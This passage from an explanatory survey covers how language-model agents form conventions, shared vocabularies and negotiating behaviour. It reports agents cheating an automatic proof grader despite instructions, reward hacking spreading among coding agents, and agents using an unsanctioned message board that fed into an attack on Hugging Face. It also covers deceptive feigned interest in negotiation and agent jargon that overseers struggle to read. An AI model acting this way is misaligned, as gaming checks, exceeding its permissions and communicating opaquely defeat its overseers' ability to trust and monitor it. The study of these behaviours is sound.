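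Three differences between the studies could explain why Passaro and colleagues' results differ from these, even though both studies gave agents only a few neighbours. Passaro and colleagues used large random networks, which contain almost no tight clusters, so little stops a local convention from being replaced. Their agents chose between two words, while Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's chose from ten letters. Their agents could also play for up to 100,000 population rounds, compared with about 100 in the other study. The same differences could explain why people with four neighbours didn't reach a global convention, since no group of people could play for 100,000 rounds.

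Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of how agents choose. In one, an agent repeats whatever has earned it the most points. In the other, called fictitious play, it predicts its partner's choice from partners' recent choices and matches it. If an agent plays M and its partner plays Q, the first rule only makes the agent less likely to repeat M, while the second leads it to choose Q. Fictitious play described the choices well. This fits the switches in Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment, although with only two letters, both rules would lead to the same choice after a single failure.

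Network structure matters most when a committed minority is trying to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues tested a network of 10,000 agents in which a few hubs had many more connections than the rest. The median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% if its members occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections. Occupying the hubs required the smallest minority in every condition. It is less clear whether networks make conventions easier to overturn in general. With random placement, the conventions of GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations were easier to overturn on sparse networks than when all agents could meet, but Llama's preferred words were harder to overturn.

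### Conformity against preference

Agreement on an arbitrary letter is harmless. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked what happens when agents prefer one of the options. They repeated the majority experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, and added a bias *h* to the formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

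A positive *h* means that an agent leans towards the first opinion when the group is evenly split. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69% of the time, and the group moves towards it. But if 95% of the group starts with the second opinion, an agent picks the first only 6% of the time. The group then stays at about 94% for the second opinion, even though most of its members would pick the first in an evenly split group.

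A large group can get stuck in this way only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

*h_c* = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, this is 0.27. With *h* = 0.4, the same group would drift back to the first opinion. The region where groups can get stuck contained more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for a small GPT-5 model. When the researchers started groups on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly separated those that stayed there from those that recovered.

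A temporary minority can push a group into such a state. Gemma agents normally converge on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". Researchers added 35 agents with a fixed preference for "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary ones, and the ordinary agents kept that preference after the 35 were removed. When the researchers did the same with 225 fixed supporters of non-renewable energy, the group returned to renewable energy after the supporters were removed. The agents had no memory in either case, so the first group's current opinions were enough to sustain its new preference.

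"Misalignment" is a strong word for a group ending up opposite to its own usual leaning, since a group that prefers cats to dogs could be misaligned in the same sense. The prompt gave agents only a list of names and opinions, and the researchers turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning where a model offered it. Agents that could give reasons, or whose choices had consequences, might resist the majority better. But the paper reports that more capable models follow the majority more closely, so there is no reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

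### Cheating among 100 mathematics agents

A practice can also spread while most of the group takes no part in it. In a Google DeepMind paper that Clark summarises in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. The agents had instructions not to cheat and a warning that the system would detect cheating. After about an hour, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic grader. Every accepted submission appeared in a shared library, so other agents could see the trick. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

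Only 14 agents cheated, five of them after initially hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected by warning others, reporting the flaw, suggesting repairs, and in one case stopping work in protest. The other 62 never noticed. The objectors outnumbered the cheats but couldn't stop them, because nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints and the agents had no way to remove a false proof.

Majority-following can't explain this, since the cheats were always a small minority. Some agents concluded from the accepted proofs that the warning was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work after cheats repeatedly finished their problems first. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often this would happen or which of these pressures mattered most.

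*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides stronger evidence, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. After the system accepted a single case of cheating on tests, cheating spread through teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when they worked alone. It also spread from neighbour to neighbour through networks of 256 agents. However, one sentence explaining how the system accepted work was enough to make some agents cheat alone, so at least part of the effect seems to come from learning what the system will accept rather than from conformity.

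One remedy is to give objectors the power to punish, but this can backfire. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement schemes to gain an advantage over competitors, even without being trained or told to. Schemes designed to prevent this resisted exploitation in three simulated environments and still penalised violations at a similar or lower cost.

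## Abbreviations and new terms among language-model agents

Language-model agents share English from the start, so they don't need a new code to communicate. But when they work together for long enough, they often shorten their instructions, coin names and give ordinary words meanings specific to the group. The naming game explains how a group settles on one of several names, but not why agents would name something they can already describe.

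### When an abbreviation pays

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and every token takes time and money. Suppose that a full instruction costs *L*, its abbreviation costs *S*, and the agents pay *D* once to agree on what the abbreviation means. After *n* uses they have saved

*n*(*L* − *S*) − *D*.

If an abbreviation shortens an instruction from 150 characters to 5 and its explanation (*D*) takes 400, the agents save characters overall from the third use. They have no reason to abbreviate an instruction that they will send only once or twice. If an agent forgets the abbreviation, it needs the explanation again. Being able to discuss the method between rounds also helps, because *D* is then close to zero if only the time spent on the task counts.

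Whoever runs the agents usually pays for long messages. An agent that adapts only through its context will respond to that expense only if the context reflects it, for instance through an instruction to be brief or a bad result after a long exchange. Without such pressure, there is no particular reason to expect short messages, and the neural networks that Chaabouni and colleagues trained produced very long ones.

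Developers can also select for brevity directly. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a method in which agents invent compact notations for reasoning, test them, and keep those that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. *EcoLANG* (2025) evolves a smaller vocabulary and more efficient sentence patterns for agents in social simulations, and reports over 20% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Both projects set out to produce a shorter language, so they show that agents can use one, but not that agents would develop one on their own.

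### GlossoGen and the sick alien

GlossoGen is an open-source platform for testing when agents do drift. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences funds the project, and Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes its main scenario, which goes roughly like this:

1. A Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, has fallen ill.
2. One agent, the stranger, can observe the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. Another, the doctor, knows the medicine but depends on the stranger's reports.
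3. The stranger describes the symptoms, the doctor sends instructions, and the stranger reports how the Veyru responds.
4. The Veyru gets worse the longer they take.
5. Afterwards the agents can hold a "postmortem", in which they review what happened and agree on ways of communicating for the next round.

The agents start in plain English, with no instruction to encode their messages and nobody to hide them from. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes a GlossoGen experiment in which an instruction shrank from a full English sentence to the five characters "@D8fB" within several rounds. The other agent still understood and acted on it. The instruction probably shrank less in tokens than in characters, because a common English word is often a single token, while an unusual string like this one may take several.

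*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that agents developed new languages only when they were under pressure to be efficient, had access to the postmortem, and ran on a strong enough underlying model, which in practice meant one of the most capable current models.

The postmortem probably matters because agents that can discuss the code in English can change how they send and interpret it at the same time, which the silent robots couldn't do. GlossoGen is therefore good evidence about what fluent agents do with a language they already have, but not about how communication starts from nothing.

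The resulting languages were compositional, so the agents could build new words from existing parts. In an invented example, if "k3" meant "cool the third face" and "h5" meant "heat the fifth", a partner could understand "h3" without an explanation. Such abbreviations take almost no effort to extend, because the agents incur *D* for the parts but not for the combinations.

Learning one of these languages was much easier than inventing it. Newcomers picked it up from usage alone and took an active part in the learning, and weaker models could learn languages they couldn't have invented. Ritualization had a similar advantage among the simulated foragers. In both cases, once the existing agents use a code consistently, only the newcomer has to change.

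Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. A weak model using a stronger model's language is a reasonable first step towards that. A language that kept improving over many generations of newcomers, beyond what any single group reached alone, would be stronger evidence.

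### What agents need to remember

An agreed abbreviation is useful only while both agents can recall it. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) varied what agents could remember in a signalling game that allowed no English. The game used eight objects, each red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw four of the objects. The sender knew which one was the target and sent a short string of letters, and the receiver guessed the target. Both then learned the right answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

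Both agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and could always see the last 20 rounds. The researchers compared this minimal memory with four additions to it, using messages of three letters from an alphabet of three. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs:

| Added memory | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 101–150 | Rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
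| Private list with ten slots | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| The same list plus a note for general rules | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Public table of codes that had worked | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The public table was the best of these. Talebirad and colleagues largely set it aside, reasoning that agents who can read meanings from a table don't have to form a convention. That seems a little strict, since the table recorded only what the agents had already used successfully. It worked like the shared stores and wiki pages in earlier experiments, where agents coordinated through the traces they left.

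The slot lists did worst because old and contradictory entries piled up in them. The note for general rules could have held an insight such as "the first letter gives the colour", but by round 30 it had usually stopped changing and only repeated the original instructions. More memory hurt the agents when they had no good way to correct it.

Agents without added memory did surprisingly well given their poor codes, in which three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. When two objects share a message, the receiver is in doubt only if both are among the four shown. That happens in 3 out of 7 rounds in which one of them is the target, and the receiver still has an even chance of guessing right. Forgetting was presumably a larger problem. Each object is the target about once in eight rounds, so about 7% of the time the current target was not the target in any of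 the previous 20 rounds.

The researchers then changed the number of possible messages. With two letters from an alphabet of five, which gives 25 messages instead of 27, agents with a notebook reached an accuracy of 0.87. Their accuracy generally rose as more messages became available, while agents without a notebook did best with a moderate number and then got worse. Having exactly eight messages for eight objects made coordination fragile, probably because there were no spare messages, so an agent couldn't correct one mistake without disturbing another word.

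Talebirad and colleagues conclude that memory design matters more than the number of messages. The evidence is mixed, because the notebook gave no advantage by the end of the comparison in the table, and most of the other settings had only one run. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents would form conventions unprompted, since the instructions told them to develop consistent ones.

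### From abbreviations to protocols

Agents can save more by agreeing on a whole routine than by shortening individual messages. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024), Marro and colleagues proposed a system called Agora that works this way. Suppose a travel agent keeps asking a weather service for forecasts:

1. The two agents begin in ordinary language.
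2. When the same kind of request keeps coming up, they negotiate a format and write it down in a text called a protocol document. It might require a city and a date in each request, and a temperature and a chance of rain in each reply.
3. Each agent writes a small program that sends or answers messages in that format.
4. Later requests identify the document, and the programs handle them without running a language model.
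5. If a program fails or an unusual request arrives, the agents return to ordinary language.

The break-even formula applies here too. Negotiating the format and writing the programs make *D* large, but *S* falls almost to zero because no model has to read or write the routine messages. Agora therefore kept ordinary language for rare exchanges and used fixed routines for frequent ones.

People can also design the format in advance. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) sets out how a model's software connects to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) sets out how agents advertise their abilities and hand over tasks. Developers can test their software against such a standard, and two agents can use it the first time they interact. But a standard covers only what its designers foresaw, and changing it requires many organisations to update. Negotiated formats can suit a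 single pair of agents, but a new agent must first obtain the document describing the format.

Agents can negotiate a protocol that people can read, as in Agora, where the protocol documents are plain text. Using a designed standard doesn't guarantee readable messages, because the standard can specify how to deliver text without restricting the text itself. Agents could then write "@D8fB" inside a message that follows the standard.

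Agents have also developed protocols without any framework for them. Baronchelli, drawing on an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood, recounts how agents found an unsanctioned message board during OpenAI's evaluations in 2026 and developed rules there for identifying themselves, sharing files, addressing particular agents and managing common resources. The words HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" came to affect what agents did. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after they met impersonators. Such a signature resembles what biologists call an index, because only an agent with the right key can produce it.

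### Phrases in eight simulated towns

Laboratory tasks like GlossoGen's repeat the same problem many times, which favours abbreviation. Emergence World, a platform built by the New York company Emergence, is much more open-ended. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which agents live in a town with more than 40 locations, real New York weather and over 120 tools. They can propose rules and vote on them, with 70% approval needed to pass. Each agent has three lasting memories: a record of events, a diary, and notes on its relationships with others. Phrases can therefore survive for days, which they couldn't among agents that remember only their last few messages.

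The company's language study, published in September 2026, followed eight populations of about ten agents each over days and weeks. No one asked the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands". Elsewhere, agents wrote "the ledger remembers" to warn each other that their past actions could be held against them. Agents soon used such phrases without explaining them, and some phrases became templates for new ones.

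"The ledger remembers" appeared more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on the Guardian's report of the study. The count alone is limited evidence of a convention, because language models tend to repeat what is already in their context, so a phrase can spread without any agent reacting to it. Stronger evidence would be agents behaving differently after reading the phrase, for example by checking a partner's record.

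Emergence ran each world only once. The study shows that local phrases can arise without anyone asking for them, but it can't show how often this happens or which features of the town cause it.

### Which names spread

Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, followed newly coined names through a much larger collection of 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Nobody had set these agents a naming task, though "in the wild" describes the towns and grids only loosely.

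In every setting, agents coined many names, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name the more they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest near the agent that had coined it. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals. A burst of new names followed when agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation.

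Most of this fits the idea that agents name what they repeatedly need to refer to. A tool that several agents use, or a proposal they must discuss before a vote, has a large *n*, and a shorter name has a smaller *S*. A new project also brings many new things to discuss at once. The low success rate is also unsurprising, because a name is of little use to its first user until others recognise it.

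The link with exposure is harder to interpret because agents near the coiner see a name more often but are also more likely to be working on the same thing and to need a word for it. An experiment could separate exposure from need by showing a new name to some randomly chosen agents and withholding it from others with the same task.

Researchers also disagree about whether the spread of a phrase counts as learning. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and argues that apparent social learning there may be "short-horizon contextual conditioning". On this view, agents react to the text in front of them and keep no lasting social memory, but the platform still changes as they reuse each other's material. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) offers some support, reporting that in the network's first three and a half days,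 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of viral templates and 93.5% of comments got no reply.

This objection is much stronger for Moltbook than for GlossoGen. A post on Moltbook can be duplicated without any receiver understanding it, but in GlossoGen a doctor and a stranger who misunderstand each other lose time and may lose the patient. A convention also doesn't depend much on whether the memory is in the agent or in the environment. The agents on the wiki kept no memories between runs but still continued to use local terms such as "R4".

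### Is it a secret language?

Press coverage of the Emergence study was dramatic. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) said up to half of the agents' messages were unintelligible. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) presented the slang as a threat to human oversight.

Baronchelli replied that the study had shown neither an entirely new language nor any deliberate attempt to hide a conversation. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. This seems right, since no one has demonstrated that the agents were trying to keep anything secret. "Up to half" is a maximum, and it depends on who is reading, because someone who opens a transcript in the third week will find it harder to follow than someone who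 has read it from the beginning.

New terms may make agents harder to oversee even when the agents aren't hiding anything. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, distinguishes observability from understandability. Emergence World logs every action and every line of dialogue, so an observer can find each use of "cold hands" in seconds. But to learn that the phrase means independent reviewers, the observer has to look at what the agents were doing when they used it and how others responded.

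Ordinary words with new meanings can be harder to catch than strings like "@D8fB", which at least alert the reader that something needs decoding. Baronchelli (2026) argues in *Neuralese in plain English* that agents can give common English words shared meanings of their own, so overseers will have to read the words alongside the agents' actions. On the message board, for example, someone who knew only the dictionary meaning of "HOLD" would not know which agents had to obey it. The board's conventions helped the agents organise the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but didn't cause it.

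GlossoGen gives more reason to worry about unreadable messages than the towns do, because its agents' code departed so far from English that people could not understand it. But these agents also had a postmortem where they could agree on conventions. If they discussed the code there in English, people could use the transcript to decode at least part of it. A language that newcomers learned from usage and then changed would be harder to decode, because the new parts may never have been defined.

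One practical test is whether a person could take an agent's place. Schmidt Sciences calls this interoperability and treats it as a separate safety concern from monitoring. A more precise test would replace one of the agents' own phrases with the observer's plain-English translation and check whether the other agents still did the same thing. If they did, the translation would probably be good enough. But if they also did the same thing after a random phrase, the original may not have meant much, which is possible for some of the jargon.

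### Do the agents only imitate people?

The training data of language models includes a great deal of human slang and descriptions of how slang arises. Barrie and Tornberg (2025) object on these grounds to Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment with letters. In *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, they argue that the models recognised the structure of the coordination game and reproduced conventions from their training data.

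It is difficult to tell whether agents invented a phrase that looks new or learned it in training. Holtz found "my human" in 9.4% of messages on Moltbook and describes it as having no parallel in human social media. But people who post in the voice of their dog or cat have written "my human" for years, so agents might have learned even this phrase in training.

Price and colleagues' follow-up experiments are more useful. They gave agents objects with no distinguishing features, so no label could describe one object better than another. The agents introduced labels anyway, and independent populations settled on different conventions. To see what this rules out, suppose that ten labels are all equally familiar to a model, and compare how often two agents would choose the same one:

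| How agents get their labels | Same population | Different populations |
|---|---|---|
| All recall the same label from training | 100% | 100% |
| Each picks a familiar label and ignores the others | 10% | 10% |
| Each population settles on a label through interaction | 100% | 10% |

Only the last row fits a result in which agents agree within each population but the populations differ. So neither recall of one stock answer nor habits shared by every agent can alone explain the agreement. The letter experiment supports the same conclusion, since some Claude populations settled on M and others on Q. Recognising the game might explain why those agents tried to match, but not which letter they chose.

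A weaker version of the objection is still possible, that all ten labels could come from training, with interaction only selecting among them. The habit of naming things and adopting a partner's words almost certainly comes from human text, at least in part. Divergence can't test this, because people who had all learned the same habit would also end up with different names in different places.

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) compared the artificial languages that evolved when pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs played a referential game. The models' vocabularies were less varied than the human ones and more often used the same word for different things. This suggests that the models' own tendencies affect their languages, beyond any imitation of people, although a poor imitation would also differ from human language.

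Conventions can form without imitation, since the urn learners and the naming-game agents had no human text to copy. But imitation may be why language models form them so quickly. A more direct test would be to repeat the experiments with models trained on text stripped of conversations and descriptions of slang, but this would be expensive, and traces of both would be hard to remove completely.

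## How two agents bargain

Agents that bargain both gain from agreeing, but each prefers a different agreement. This differs from choosing a shared name for an object, where an agent loses nothing if the other agent's name is adopted. A bargaining problem consists of an amount to divide, the possible divisions, and each agent's outside option, which is what it gets without a deal. The surplus is the amount by which a deal improves on the two outside options combined.

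### Nash's solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet. No other division should be better for both agents, and agents in identical positions should get the same. The result should not depend on the units in which either agent measures its gains, or on whether options that nobody would have chosen are available. Only one division meets all of these conditions, and it is the one that maximises

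(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u* is what an agent gets from the deal and *d* is its outside option.

Suppose two agents divide 100 points, and without a deal the first gets 20 and the second gets 0. If the first agent's share is *x*, the product of their gains from a deal is (*x* − 20)(100 − *x*). The solution is the split that makes this product largest, which is 60 to 40. The product is 1,600 there, compared with 1,500 at *x* = 50 or *x* = 70. Each agent gets its outside option plus half of the 80-point surplus. With equal outside options the solution is an equal split, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) notes in its review of the theory.

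### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Nash's conditions describe the outcome but not how the agents reach it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process in 1982. Two agents take turns proposing how to divide an amount of 1, with no limit on the number of rounds. If the responder refuses, it makes the next proposal, but each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by a discount factor *d* below 1.

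Let *x* be the share that a proposer can get, and suppose that both agents have the same *d*. A responder that refuses becomes the proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* now. The proposer therefore has to offer *dx* and can keep the rest, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives

*x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.526 and the responder 0.474. The proposer's advantage comes entirely from the cost of delay, and it disappears as *d* approaches 1. If the discount factors differ, the same reasoning gives the proposer

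*x* = (1 − *d*_resp) / (1 − *d*_prop *d*_resp).

| Proposer's discount factor | Responder's discount factor | Proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.526 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.938 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.156 |

The more patient agent gets most of the amount whether or not it goes first, because it loses less by refusing an offer and waiting. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that the agents also agree in the first round. Both can work out where haggling would lead, so neither gains by starting it.

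Patience also seems to help in real bargaining, which is slower. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites a 2020 study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

### How learners come to refuse and concede

A reinforcement learner learns when to refuse an offer from experience rather than by solving these equations. If later rounds have usually brought more than accepting immediately would have, training makes refusal more likely. The agent ends up with a rough threshold below which it refuses, much like *dx* in Rubinstein's model. It learns to concede because demanding too much risks getting nothing. Suppose that a partner accepts a demand worth 9 points 30% of the time and a demand worth 6 points 80% of the time, and that a refusal ends the game. The larger demand earns 2.7 points on average and the smaller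 one 4.8, so the learner comes to ask for less.

The partner is also learning, so these probabilities keep changing. On the last turn, even a tiny offer is better than nothing, and when a learner is rewarded for accepting tiny offers, its partner learns to make them.

### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game had zero to five of each item, and each agent had its own values for them, from 0 to 10 per item, which its partner could not see. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

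The agents had two channels, which the researchers could open or close separately. The proposal channel showed each agent the division its partner was proposing, and a proposal was binding if accepted. The cheap-talk channel carried messages of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11, none of which had a meaning at the start. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made binding proposals, but their partners had to accept or refuse them unseen.

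Selfish agents received only their own points, and prosocial agents received the sum of both agents' points. The table gives the points that each kind of pair earned together, as a fraction of the most they could have earned:

| Open channels | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cheap talk | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents used the proposals and ignored the cheap talk. In one game, there were five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A's opening proposal was invalid, because it asked for four strawberries. The next three proposals were:

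| Proposer | What it would keep | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 peppers, 2 cherries | 30 | 38 |
| A | 3 peppers, 4 cherries | 52 | 21 |
| B | 4 peppers, 1 cherry | 37 | 35 |

They settled on the last of these. B gave up one more cherry than it had first proposed, so B lost 3 points and A gained 7. Their total of 72 points was close to the maximum of 77.

The selfish agents' symbols carried almost no information. Most messages repeated a single symbol, and a classifier given them identified the agents' values only slightly more often than chance. With prosocial pairs, the classifier identified B's values 81% of the time but A's only 26%. B seems to have reported what it wanted, and A worked out the best division.

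Cao and colleagues conclude that agents need to cooperate for language to emerge, which seems too strong. Without the proposal channel, a selfish agent could promise its partner the cherries and secretly keep them, and no partner would remember the lie in a later game. The agent therefore had far more reason to lie than it would in most bargaining. Noukhovitch and colleagues later found that agents can learn to communicate when their interests conflict only partly. Communication also helped the prosocial pairs only slightly, because they did well without it. One agent could take everything it valued, which was often close to the best division for the pair.

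The rule for ending the game also affected the results. When the agents always had ten turns, the agent that went first could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept or get nothing. Selfish pairs with the proposal channel then took 9.99 turns on average, and their joint score fell from 0.87 to 0.76. In the main experiments, the researchers prevented this by drawing the number of turns at random.

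In another experiment, one agent trained with ten partners, some of them prosocial. Selfish agents generally did better against the prosocial partners when every partner had a name tag. The score of a selfish agent that went first and used only proposals rose from 0.81 without name tags to 0.96 with them. So agents could learn which partners to exploit from how those partners had negotiated before.

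### Negotiating in English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used a similar task but had their agents negotiate in English. Two parties divided five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each party, but neither could see how the other valued each item. Both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 such dialogues between people and trained a network to imitate them.

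Two methods improved on imitation. In reinforcement learning, the network negotiated with a copy of itself and received its score as a reward. In planning, the agent generated ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

| Agent | Its score and the imitator's | Its score and the person's | Games with people that ended in a deal |
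|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reward | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements beat the imitator easily. It also scored higher than the people it played, but no higher than the imitator had scored against people. It often rephrased the same demand, and people preferred to walk away with nothing. The imitator gave in, so the agent had never learned that stubbornness could lose it the deal.

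Lewis and colleagues also found many cases of feigned interest. In one game, the agent valued only the two hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, and when the person refused, it "gave up" the four worthless books and kept the hats for a perfect score. The researchers call this deception, and it gave a false impression of which items the agent valued, but an agent can behave this way without planning to deceive. If openings that ask for too much tend to lead to higher scores, both training and simulated conversations will favour them.

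During reinforcement learning, the researchers updated only one of the two networks, because updating both made their messages drift away from English. The reward depended on how the items were divided, so nothing kept the wording grammatical when both networks could change together. Using a partner that had learned only from human dialogues kept the messages closer to English, as did regular further training on those dialogues. Some news stories in 2017 exaggerated the drift, reporting that the chatbots had invented their own language and had to be shut down.

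### Deals between language models

Current language-model agents negotiate in fluent English without special training. *PieArena* (2026) compares them with students at an elite business school, and several agents matched or exceeded the students. Agents also nearly always reach a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run an online shop for a simulated year, 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without one.

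*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with theory. A buyer and a seller negotiate the number of units to trade and the total payment, alternating offers for up to ten rounds. Both know the costs, the retail price and each other's discount factors, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). Liang and Xu calculated the equilibrium for each condition and ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models.

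In the main experiment, where each model negotiated with itself, the results were:

| Models | Deals | Rounds | Share of the possible surplus | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest from each company | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The agents found good deals but took too long to reach them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth only 81% of the same deal in the first. Some delay can occur even in equilibrium, because a buyer with low demand may have to refuse an offer to show that its demand is low, but this adds at most one round.

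Sellers that made the first offer proposed an average of 60.5 units, roughly halfway between low and high demand. In equilibrium, the seller opens with an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer counters. An offer in the middle suits neither type of buyer, so the agents needed more rounds to correct it.

### Who gets the larger share

Patience increased an agent's share of the surplus, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but by less than predicted. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the discount factors were swapped, the buyer got 71%, compared with a predicted share of about 91%. Going first made almost no difference.

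In Liang and Xu's analysis, four factors together explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounts for 90% of that 15%. Much of the remaining 85% presumably comes from chance and from differences between companies' models, which the analysis left out.

Those differences were large. The table shows how the strongest models divided the surplus, first when each negotiated with itself and then against the other two:

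| Model | Buyer's share against itself | Its share as buyer against others | Its share as seller against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max looks like a strong buyer when it negotiates with itself mostly because it is a weak seller, so games against copies of itself are a poor way to judge a negotiator. Between models from the same company, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 got 65% of the surplus when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it.

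Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail negotiations, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were equally capable. That 2% of the price could be a much larger share of the surplus, which is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If those limits are $1,000 and $900, an extra $19 on a price of $950 is 19% of the surplus.

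Private information doesn't reliably help language models either, although in theory it should usually increase an agent's share. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), all five models did worse as sellers when they knew something about the car that the buyer did not. On a scale where zero means equal gains, the seller's disadvantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Perhaps the informed agents disclosed too much, or the uninformed ones protected themselves by bidding low.

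More results are coming from Yale University, which announced in December 2026 that researchers had analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which performs best and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or identify the winner.

### Prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that then played over 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that warm agents did better overall, while aggressive ones sometimes won strong terms but more often failed to agree. Lewis and colleagues' agents showed the same trade-off when they played people. However, entrants who asked for warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways, so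 the competition can't show how much warmth itself contributed.

Wording can also affect how two agents divide a deal, even when both are copies of the same model and so equally able to use language. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%.

An agent's owner can also choose how patient the agent should be. A round takes seconds, so the discount factor in the prompt doesn't have to match the owner's actual loss from delay. Liang and Xu recommend treating it as a setting to optimise. In their experiment, however, each agent was told the other's discount factor and had no reason to doubt it. In an actual sale, the buyer couldn't verify a seller's claim to be patient, and every seller would want to make that claim.

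It is uncertain whether prompts matter more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market in which Claude agents traded books, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Deals worse than no deal

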